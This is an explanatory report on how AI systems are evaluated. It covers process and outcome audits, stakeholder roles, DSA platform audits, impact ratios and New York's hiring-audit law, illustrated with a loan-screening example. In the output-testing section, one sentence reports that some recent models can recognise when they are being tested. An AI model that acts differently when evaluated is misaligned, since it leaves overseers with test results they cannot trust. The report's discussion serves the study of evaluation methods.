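# What AI evaluations examine and whom they include: process, outcome and stakeholder participation

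## Process, outcome and stakeholders: the terms explained

An evaluation of an AI system is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the system, the model inside it or the organisation that operates it. This is roughly the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It is broad enough to include a hospital checking a diagnostic tool against last year's scans, a regulator reading a company's internal risk files, and a journalist sending made-up CVs to a hiring system.

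Anyone planning an evaluation has to decide whether to examine how people built and run the system, what the system produces, or both. They also have to decide whose knowledge and judgement to draw on, which might be only the engineers' or might include that of the people the system affects. Researchers usually describe these choices with the words "process", "outcome" and "stakeholder", but they use the words loosely, especially "outcome", so two evaluators who both report on "outcomes" may have examined quite different things.

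### A loan-screening example

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning system to screen personal loan applications. The system takes in an applicant's income, debts, postcode and repayment history and returns a score from 0 to 100. The bank automatically refuses anyone who scores below 40 and approves anyone who scores above 75. A loan officer who can see the score decides the cases in between.

A process question would be whether anyone at the bank dealt with a gap in its training data, which has no repayment records for people the bank refused. An evaluator would look for the answer in design documents and in interviews with the people who chose the data.

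An output question would be whether applications that differ only in postcode receive different scores. To answer it, the evaluator needs little more than a way to query the system.

One effect question is what happens to people after they are refused a loan. Do they borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or put off a car repair and lose a job? Would they have fared better when loan officers read every file by hand? Answering these questions is slow and costs more, because the evaluator has to follow people for months and needs a comparison group.

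A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. The postcode pairs might get identical scores, but loan officers might still approve more middle-band applicants from the districts they know. The effects would then be uneven despite the even-handed outputs.

### What "outcome" means

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "outcome" for whatever each stage of development produces, such as data, models and experimental results. The bank's cleaned dataset is an outcome in this sense. A finding that the old paper procedure works better than the planned system would is also an outcome, even if nobody has written any code yet. These outcomes can exist even if no applicant has ever encountered the system.

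*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a survey of research on AI audits, draws a different contrast, between process-oriented and technology-oriented audits. Process-oriented audits examine a technology provider's governance structures and quality management. Technology-oriented audits examine the properties and capabilities of the system itself, typically by feeding it varied inputs and assessing the outputs. An outsider can often do this without the company's cooperation, as with the postcode pairs. A process-oriented auditor can find the source of a fault, such as an unrepresentative training set or weak testing. Mökander regards the approaches as compatible and wants auditors to include input-output tests in broader procedures.

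Kim and colleagues cite his distinction as grounds for their own demand that evaluators look at process and outcome. That is how a system's properties came to count as its "outcome", although Mökander's word for them is "technology". (His own terms wobble a little. In one passage he describes input-output testing as "impact-oriented", and elsewhere he keeps "impact audits" for studies of the effects that outputs have.)

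Other writers use "outcome" to mean what happens to people. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, separates a model's primary effects, which are its immediate outputs in isolated settings, from the secondary effects of those outputs in daily life. One of its examples of a secondary effect is the psychological trouble linked to over-reliance on chatbots, which builds up over many conversations, so an evaluator who checks single replies will miss it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements, but an evaluator needs the other two layers to judge whether those statements lead to harm.

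*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) leaves open whether the right outcome measure for such a tool is a change in the AI system or the resulting harm to the people affected. This ambiguity matters when choosing a measure, because the bank could do well on one and badly on the other.

The evaluation of public programmes has an older and tidier vocabulary. In GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, outputs are the products or services that a programme delivers and outcomes are its desired results. An earlier GAO glossary has outcome evaluation take in both, along with unintended effects. That arrangement suits AI well, and the terms from here on follow it:

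- A process evaluation examines how people designed, built, deployed and governed a system.
- An outcome evaluation examines what the system produces, meaning both its outputs and its effects.
- An output is what the system returns for a given input, such as the loan score.
- An effect is what happens to people or institutions because someone uses the system, such as a refusal and the dearer loan that follows it.
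- A stage result is what Kim and colleagues call an outcome: a product of one step of development.

Stage results can be evidence of process or of outcome. The bank's training data shows how its staff worked, while its test report records outputs. Some work on language models, such as *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), instead uses "process" to mean the model's own reasoning.

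### The lifecycle and the people in it

A system's lifecycle is the series of steps from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides it into nine stages.

| Stage | What people do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Decide what problem to solve and whether AI would improve on current practice | Executives ask whether scoring would beat reading every file |
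| Problem formulation | Turn the business need into technical choices | The team chooses to predict default within two years |
| Data collection | Select, sample, label and link data | Engineers pull ten years of repayment records |
| Data processing | Clean the data and make it usable | They fill gaps in the income field and compute debt ratios |
| Statistical modelling | Choose a type of model and fit it to the data | Data scientists compare several models and keep one |
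| Testing | Check that the software works correctly | They feed in odd and incomplete applications |
| Validation | Judge whether performance is good enough for use | They compare accuracy across groups with the bank's own limits |
| Deployment | Fit the model into a larger decision process | The bank sets the cut-offs at 40 and 75 |
| Monitoring | Record the model's behaviour over time and respond to it | Analysts watch for a rise in defaults among approved borrowers |

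The team makes some of its most important choices early. If it chooses to predict whether borrowers will default within two years, a borrower who repays on time by skipping meals counts as a success, and later testing against that target will not reveal the hardship.

Kuehnert and colleagues also name six stakeholder roles. Leaders set goals and high-level policy; at the bank, the head of consumer lending does this. Designers turn those goals into a technical problem and plan how people will use the system; at the bank, the product manager and the compliance expert do this. Developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers test the model on data beyond its training and test sets, pilot it and fit it into existing systems. End-users use its output in the organisation's work. Impacted communities, or affected people, are those the system affects directly or indirectly, along with their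 advocates and representatives.

The end-user here is the loan officer. The applicant, who never sees the score, is an affected person. So are the applicant's family, and the debt-advice charity that speaks for them belongs to the same group. With a chatbot, one person may be both end-user and affected person, which makes it easy to forget that consulting users often leaves out the people with the most to lose. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policing software, whose makers naturally put police officers' needs first, while the residents whose safety is at stake may want something else.

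Real organisations do not fit the scheme neatly. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages and roles are fluid, since developers often help to formulate the problem and deployment overlaps with monitoring. At a public agency that Kim and colleagues studied, three of the interviewees were each designer, developer and deployer. Kuehnert and colleagues list auditors among the deployers, which fits auditors on a company's own staff, but an independent evaluator has none of the six roles.

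### Tests, audits, assurance and impact assessments

A benchmark test is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The bank might run its model on a standard file of old loans and report how often it predicted default correctly, which would be evidence about the model's outputs. *Reality Check* (2025) finds that benchmarking alone is too limited for investigating the second-order effects of AI in use.

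An audit is an evaluation against stated criteria that ends in reported findings. The criteria can come from law, technical standards or voluntary ethical principles, and Mökander adds that the auditor must be operationally independent of the party being audited. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) also require an audit to have a concrete target and to serve to hold someone accountable, so they left out of their survey many academic papers that study fairness in the abstract. Verification is narrower and means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as the bank's statement that it no longer feeds postcodes to the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit combines verification with evaluation.

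An impact assessment usually comes earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes it as a set of prompts, workshops, documents and discussions through which developers and other stakeholders explore how a system will affect people, including both good and bad effects. A risk assessment is similar but covers only harmful outcomes and their likelihood. Both are mostly forecasts and are easily confused with what GAO calls an impact evaluation, in which the evaluator estimates what would have happened without the programme. The bank could assess the likely impact of its system in an afternoon's workshop before launch, but an impact evaluation would require results from real applicants and something to compare them with.

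Assurance is evaluation throughout a system's lifecycle, meant to justify confidence in the system and the organisation behind it. Kim and colleagues borrow the term from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also covers the processes that produce its records. They distinguish AI assurance from AI audits because it covers process as well as outcome, runs throughout development instead of mainly after deployment, and is intended more for improvement than for finding faults.

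Kim and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone makes this distinction. Mökander calls examinations of governance "audits". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors continually examine company practices as well as systems, which is close to what Kim and colleagues mean by assurance. Readers learn more from what the evaluator examined, when, and against which criteria than from what the report is called.

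### Who counts as a third party

Raji and colleagues describe a convention that classifies auditors by their relation to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, someone who has a contract with the company examines it, as when a public agency buys an AI product and checks it for bias, or hires someone to check. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose examines it.

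The trouble starts with paid consultants. Suppose the bank hires an accounting firm to audit its loan system:

- On the convention that Raji and colleagues describe, the firm can be a third party. Their own example is a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.
- In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the firm is a second party, because it works under contract with the developer.
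- In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it is an "external" auditor, and third parties are regulators, journalists and others whom the audited organisation did not hire.
- For Birhane and colleagues it is an internal auditor, since any contractual tie to the target is enough.
- Kim and colleagues ask only that the evaluator be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that might admit the bank's own audit department, though they clearly have outsiders in mind.

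In this report, a third party is an evaluator independent of the organisation that builds or deploys the system. That independence is a matter of degree when the organisation pays the evaluator. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of a consultancy's audit of HireVue, a hiring-software company, as an example of what can go wrong when the client controls publication. They recommend examining the actual arrangements, such as who selects the auditor, who pays and what becomes public, rather than relying on labels.

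### Two complaints about current practice

Kim and colleagues open by objecting that few approaches to evaluating AI look at both the process behind a system and its outcomes, and that most concentrate on technical staff.

Kim and colleagues rely on Mökander for the charge about process and outcome, but he makes a slightly different point. He writes that research on technology-oriented audits and research on process-oriented audits are both flourishing but seldom in dialogue, and he wants the two joined. His remark about researchers doesn't by itself establish how many working evaluations cover both. An evaluator who read the bank's governance files and inspected its dataset and test reports would have covered process and outcome as Kim and colleagues use the terms, but might still know nothing about what happened to the applicants. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that model builders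 currently test isolated capabilities, when deployment stakeholders should be studying downstream impacts.

The charge about technical staff has wider support, though slightly less than the citations suggest. Kuehnert and colleagues find that tools for responsible AI mostly serve designers and developers and neglect leaders, deployers, end-users and affected people. But Kuehnert and Kim are joint first authors of both papers, so both come largely from one research group. Raji and colleagues argue separately that internal audits tend to address the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to limit liability, and can omit those of affected communities.

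Fixing one problem would not fix the other. The bank could commission a study of its process, outputs and effects in which the evaluator speaks to nobody outside the data team. It could also convene a panel of refused applicants and show them only accuracy figures.

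## Evaluating how a system was built

A process evaluator works mostly from written records and people's memories. The bank in the loan-screening example could bring one in before its system scored any applicants. Years later, an evaluator might use the same records to explain why two applicants from different postcodes got different scores. Much of the method comes from financial auditing and from industries such as aviation and medical devices, where inspectors examine how a manufacturer works as well as its products.

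### Five steps at the bank

The evaluator first chooses the criteria that the bank's conduct will either meet or fail. "The bank develops AI responsibly" is useless as a criterion because almost any conduct fits it. A team can fail a more specific criterion, such as "Before choosing what the model predicts, the team records the alternatives and why it rejected them." Criteria may come from a law, a standard or the bank's own policy, and whoever writes them largely determines what the evaluation can find. If the policy never mentions people the bank previously refused, an evaluator who relies on it has no reason to ask about their missing repayment records.

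Next the evaluator collects documents: the project proposal, the minutes of the meeting where the team chose default within two years as the target, a description of the training data, the log of models tried, the test report, and the approval of the cut-offs at 40 and 75. The evaluator checks when each was written, because a memo from the week of a decision is evidence of what the team knew at the time, whereas one from the week before the audit was probably written with the audit in mind. Missing records can also be informative. If nobody can find a reason for setting the lower cut-off at 40, the team may not have had one.

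Interviews cover what nobody wrote down. The evaluator separately asks the data scientist, the product manager and the compliance expert who decided to keep postcodes in the model and what they themselves expected postcodes to add. Loan officers are worth interviewing for an hour each because they know how a score of 60 is handled on a busy Friday.

The evaluator then checks whether practice matches the records. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques that accounting firms brought to this work from financial auditing: inspecting records, observing a procedure, questioning staff, asking outsiders for confirmation, and independently repeating a procedure. At the bank, the evaluator might rerun the data-cleaning script on the raw records to see whether it produces the dataset the team described. If policy requires officers to read every middle-band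 application, the evaluator can pull fifty of those files and look for signs that an officer read them.

Finally, the report ties each finding to a criterion, the evidence and, where possible, a cause. For example, an evaluator might find that the team knew in March that records of refused applicants were missing and did nothing, and recommend that the head of consumer lending decide on a remedy by June. A useful report also lists what the evaluator asked for but didn't get.

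### Four instruments

An early template for all this came from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google. They designed an audit that a company's own staff would run before launch, in five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and the company's ethical principles. The auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
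2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who did what, interview the engineers and begin a list of possible failures.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors work through a checklist of documents, including a "datasheet" on the origin of the data and a "model card" on the model's intended use and performance. If documents are missing, they can make the team write them.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to provoke the failures on their list and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
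5. **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers agree a plan for reducing the risks, or the company drops the project.

Raji and colleagues tried the framework on two invented clients. For a photo booth that fires when people smile, the audit found that most of the training images were of people under 46, and that the design would exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling. For a tool that screens reports of child abuse, they thought the company might have to stall or cancel the work. These cases illustrate what an audit would involve, but they can't show that it works. Because the framework includes a testing stage, it covers outputs as well as process.

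Ethics-based auditing is a looser family of methods. The auditor compares the past or present conduct of a person, department or system with ethical principles chosen beforehand, which usually go beyond what the law requires. Evidence can include documents, source code, consultations and tests. The auditor may work for the organisation but must be outside the normal chain of command. The auditor tries to show which values are built into a system and leaves managers to decide what to do about them. A weakness of this flexibility is that the bank could choose principles its system already satisfies.

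Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. To earn a certificate, the organisation must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside certification body reads the documents, then visits and uses interviews and samples of records to check that staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body normally returns every year. The certificate covers the management system, not the model, so the bank could earn one with a mediocre loan model if it had assessed the risks, judged them acceptable under its own criteria and recorded the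 judgement.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and leads to no certificate. It sorts good practice into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and accountability. "Map" covers a system's purpose, setting and likely effects, after which an organisation should be able to decide whether to go ahead at all. "Measure" covers testing and tracking risks, and "Manage" covers acting on them, including switching a system off. NIST recommends bringing in assessors who did not build the system, but nobody enforces this. If the bank says it follows the framework, a customer learns very little unless the bank also shows its records.

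| Instrument | Source of the criteria | Evidence | Who supplies it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit of Raji and colleagues | The company's AI principles | Project documents, interviews, tests | Product team and auditors | The company's audit team |
| Ethics-based auditing | Any coherent set of ethical principles | Documents, code, consultations, tests | Mainly the organisation | An auditor outside the chain of command |
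| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standard and the organisation's own policy | Records, interviews, observation | The organisation | A certification body that the organisation pays |
| NIST framework | A list of good practices that users adapt | Whatever the organisation finds adequate | The organisation, ideally with outsiders | Usually the organisation |

In every row, the organisation supplies most of the evidence, and in most it has a large say in the criteria.

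### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, applies process auditing on a large scale. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the "systemic risks" they create, including illegal content and harm to children, elections or public health, and must reduce them. They must also hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they have met these and other duties, and then publish the auditor's report. The auditor examines recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next, and the software behind content moderation and advertising. In August 2026 the European Commission extended these duties to the chatbot ChatGPT (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit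 designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

Auditors have mostly treated the duty to assess risks as a matter of paperwork. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen first-round reports, published in late 2024. He found that auditors checked whether a platform had a documented procedure, whether it linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its policies broadly matched the law's formal requirements. In at least three reports, auditors recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but they did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

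One failed duty is enough to make a platform's overall opinion negative, even if the platform meets most of the law's requirements. In the first round, Tech Policy Press put average compliance above 85 percent of those requirements, while Compact, a Dutch IT-audit magazine, found negative conclusions in every report except Wikipedia's. In the second round, KPMG (2026) found that positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 percent and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent, although 19 of 21 platforms still got a negative opinion overall. KPMG, one of the auditors, calls this steady improvement. Its percentages add up to 100 without including conclusions that auditors withheld, so if a platform went from a negative conclusion to a withheld one, the average would seem to rise.

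In the first round, auditors found faults at almost every platform, but only X (formerly Twitter) received any negative conclusions on the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties are the most open-ended part of the law, and auditors had no settled benchmark for them.

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested three duties in four first-round reports:

| Duty | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
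|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared outputs before and after a change of settings | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Left age detection unexamined, citing a Commission investigation |
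| Target no adverts by sensitive data, such as health | Found that advertisers cannot select such categories | Pointed to the advertiser's contractual responsibility for its data | Tested that the system blocks banned keywords |

KPMG was the most open about what it could not establish, which made TikTok look worse. YouTube received a positive conclusion on an accuracy claim without supporting figures. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audits, so the confidential annexes may contain better methods, but users comparing platforms also have only the public versions. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar pattern in the rules on influencer advertising, where auditors passed all eight platforms studied although they interpreted the duty differently.

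Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces much of this to the criteria. EY's criteria for Facebook copied the legal text and added the company's own definitions of the legal terms where available. Their contract said that EY would give no legal interpretations, so Facebook could define "frequently" posting illegal content as seven infringements in a year, and EY would audit it against that definition. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's profiled feed came back on after users switched it off. EY did not flag this, and Holznagel suspects that this was because it had never worked out what the law required of the option to switch off the feed. He does credit the audits with making the companies' definitions public.

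He also objects that the large audit firms often declined to give a conclusion where the Commission was already investigating a platform, on the grounds that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Four platforms, including TikTok, received no conclusion on systemic risk for this reason. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this practice, and Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that in November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed can draw users into harmful runs of similar videos. Assessing this risk was one of the duties on which KPMG's first audit had given no conclusion.

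The auditors have a partial defence, because the duties were new and, as Holznagel accepts, the Commission's detailed rules steer auditors towards procedure and require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Clearer benchmarks may already be helping. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that most companies now compare their own procedures with those guidelines. In the latest round of audits, the consultancy FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

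Affected people have little part in this process. The rules require auditors to describe how assumptions about risk were tested with the groups concerned, but *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rules don't provide for public participation in the audit itself.

### The case for examining process

Critics of the DSA audits mostly want better audits, and there are good reasons to examine process. One is that it can reveal problems before launch. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when a system may already have hurt people. An insider can find the gap in the bank's training data while it is still easy to fill. The DSA similarly requires platforms to assess new features before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact on risk. Albert cites TikTok's withdrawal of a rewards programme from the EU as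 an example of what can happen when a company skips that step.

Process evidence also helps find causes. Suppose a test shows that applicants from one district get lower scores. The reason might be the postcode itself, an error in the income field, or a branch that closed and left few repayment records. Each needs a different fix, and evaluators may not be able to identify the cause from the scores alone. Raji and colleagues admit that tracing a fault is harder in AI than in aircraft, because a model mixes its data sources and a change to one part can alter everything else.

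The strongest argument for evaluating how a system was built is that some choices are made before there is any output to test. Measuring accuracy can't settle whether a child-welfare agency should let software help decide which families to investigate, when a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child in danger. Later tests can't assess the bank's choice to predict default either, but an evaluator who reads the minutes can ask what else the team considered and whether anyone proposed keeping the old procedure.

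A sceptic could object that the evaluator only asks questions while managers make the decisions. Raji and colleagues rely on aviation's safety record of about one commercial accident per two million flights. But manufacturers, airlines and regulators all contributed to that record, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened in the same industry. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a better process leads to better AI systems.

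### How process evaluations fail

People who expect an audit write their documents with the auditor in mind. The 2020 framework encourages this by letting auditors have teams fill in missing documents after the fact. A company's explanations of its own system can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would not be checking the company's claims independently.

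The usual remedy is to demand evidence that is hard to produce afterwards, such as dated version histories, or to repeat the procedure independently. Auditors can also refuse to assume that a document exists until they have seen it. When X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately but did not produce the assessment, FTI counted this among X's failings.

A second failure, harder to detect from the files, occurs when everyone follows the procedure but it does no good. *The argument for holistic AI audits* warns that DSA audits could miss well-intentioned but ineffective safeguards, since auditors need not examine outputs closely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an older example from privacy. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance during a period when it lost several court rulings over its services. The assessors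 had measured the company against its own goals. Solarova and colleagues propose adding automated accounts that behave like users and record what the platform shows them. They would keep the conventional audit because such accounts can't examine a company's security practices or governance.

"Audit-washing" is the German Marshall Fund's term for using a weak audit to give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. It can happen even with a tough auditor. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, commissioned a civil rights audit from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a civil rights lawyer. Their 89-page final report in 2020 was scathing. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and it was not obliged to adopt any. The German Marshall Fund proposes fixing in advance who audits, what they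 examine, why, and by what standard, so that readers can compare audits and hold companies to the results.

The DSA partly does this. Auditors must recommend remedies when a conclusion is not positive, and the platform must publish a response. But before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms might standardise and dilute the audits. EY, Deloitte and KPMG later carried out 17 of the first 19.

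X's audits show how much still depends on the company's choices. After FTI's critical first report, X declined to follow its recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation. X then chose a new auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO belonged to an industry group whose published guidance already advised auditors to withhold conclusions in such cases. The change of auditor was not unusual in itself, since some other EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence.

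## Evaluating what a system produces

The DSA auditors mostly checked whether platforms had followed a procedure. An outcome evaluator instead examines the scores, decisions or texts that a system returns and what happens to people afterwards. What users, such as the bank's loan officers, do with the outputs comes between the two.

### Testing outputs

The most common way to evaluate a system's output is a benchmark test. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that benchmarks make comparisons between models consistent and repeatable. But developers can tune a model to a test until a high score no longer predicts good performance elsewhere. Test questions also leak into training data, and some recent models can recognise when they are being tested.

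An average score can also hide differences between groups, so evaluators calculate error rates separately for each one. Suppose the bank tests its model on 2,000 old loans, half to city borrowers and half to rural ones, and the model is 90 percent accurate for both groups. Of the 900 city borrowers who repaid, it wrongly marks 45, or 5 percent, as likely defaulters. Of the 800 rural borrowers who repaid, it wrongly marks 80, or 10 percent. A rural borrower who repays is therefore twice as likely to be wrongly marked as a city borrower who repays. Accuracy is still equal because the model misses 55 of the 100 city defaulters but only 20 of the 200 rural ones.

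This test has the same gap as the bank's training data, so it can't count the reliable borrowers whom the bank turned away.

### Testing the system with its users

A loan officer may ignore a model's score, rely on it, or use it to justify a decision they have partly made. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two ways to learn more. In a user study, evaluators examine how practitioners use the tool. In a shadowing study, the system runs on real cases and evaluators see its outputs, but nobody acts on them. For example, a bank could run its model for three months without showing officers the scores, then pull the files where the model and the officer disagreed. This would not expose applicants to the model's mistakes, but it also would not show how officers would react to the scores.

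To find out whether the model changes loan officers' decisions, the bank has to compare decisions made with and without it. It might give forty officers the same fifty files with mid-range scores and randomly choose which files each officer sees with the score attached. If officers refuse 30 percent of the files with a score and 20 percent of those without, the score is changing their decisions. The bank would still need repayment records or some other standard to judge whether the changes were improvements.

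*Reality Check* proposes a larger version called field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a live system in a protected environment, in several sessions over days or weeks. The evaluators randomise and blind the experiment to reduce bias, collect logs and surveys, and label the conversations for particular events. They also ask participants what they did next, which a test of right and wrong answers leaves out. Field testing works well alongside red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A red team might find a way to get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, and a field test could then show how often ordinary users receive it.

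### Measuring effects after deployment

To measure effects, an evaluator needs a result that matters to people, enough time for it to appear, and an estimate of what would have happened without the system. The estimate is usually the hardest to get. The obvious comparison is with the previous practice, which at the bank was having loan officers read every file.

Say the bank introduces scoring in ten branches and keeps ten others unchanged for a year. In the scoring branches, the share of applicants who take out a high-cost loan elsewhere within six months rises from 12 to 17 percent. The share also rises in the other branches, from 12 to 15 percent, perhaps because rents went up. The better estimate of the system's effect is the two-point difference between these increases, rather than the five points a before-and-after comparison would give, provided the share would have changed by the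 same amount in both groups without scoring. That assumption is much safer if the bank picks the ten scoring branches at random.

The bank's cut-off also allows a comparison between applicants just below it and just above it. Those who score 39 are refused automatically and those who score 41 go to a loan officer, but the two groups are otherwise nearly alike. If their finances diverge over the next year, the automatic refusal is a likely reason. The finding would apply only to people near the cut-off, and it wouldn't show whether scoring as a whole works better than the old procedure.

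### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In US employment, the standard measure of uneven outputs is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who advance) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

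Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a disparity that may amount to discrimination. The women in this example are at exactly 0.8, and one fewer success would put them below it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, calls the four-fifths threshold a rule of thumb. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, particularly in small samples. If 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women advance, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would make the rates equal. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of a large hiring-software vendor, therefore follows EEOC guidance by also requiring disparities to be statistically significant.

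A high ratio doesn't show that a tool is harmless either. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 while rejecting good candidates from every group. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law any screening device is judged on whether it measures what the job requires. The impact ratio doesn't measure that. It also covers only the groups someone chose to count, so a tool could reject everyone over 55 and still have perfect ratios for race and sex.

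Pooling different jobs can hide disparities even in the groups that evaluators do count. Here is an invented employer with two openings:

| Position | Black applicants who advance | White applicants who advance | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (White applicants) |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

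The tool passes the four-fifths rule perfectly overall but fails it for both jobs. The warehouse figures do not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found roughly this pattern in 4 million real applications for about 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their own group. About 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced at the most-favoured group's rate, a disparity that averages across positions had concealed.

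Totals can also hide disparities at individual steps of hiring. If a tool shortlists too few women and interviewers then favour the women who remain, the final numbers can look even. An end-to-end audit, such as the audit of a public employment agency in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), can check each step for disparities.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

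The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers interview everyone above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 might interview 16 men and 4 women, for a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law's use of the median for this reason.

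The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, or what human recruiters do after the software runs. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and they have often left out Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants for this reason.

An audit may not describe the employer that posts it, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use "test data" when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who generated fake applicant scores with a random-number function, and they question whether such results have any relation to the tool's impact. They also found identical figures in audits posted by different companies, and think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published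 results from the same analyses.

#### Few audits, and gaps in those that exist

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to thirty minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these numbers reflect widespread violations. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets that test, and two employers could use the same software and correctly reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance"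 for this situation, in which a missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law, uses an exempt tool or uses no tool at all.

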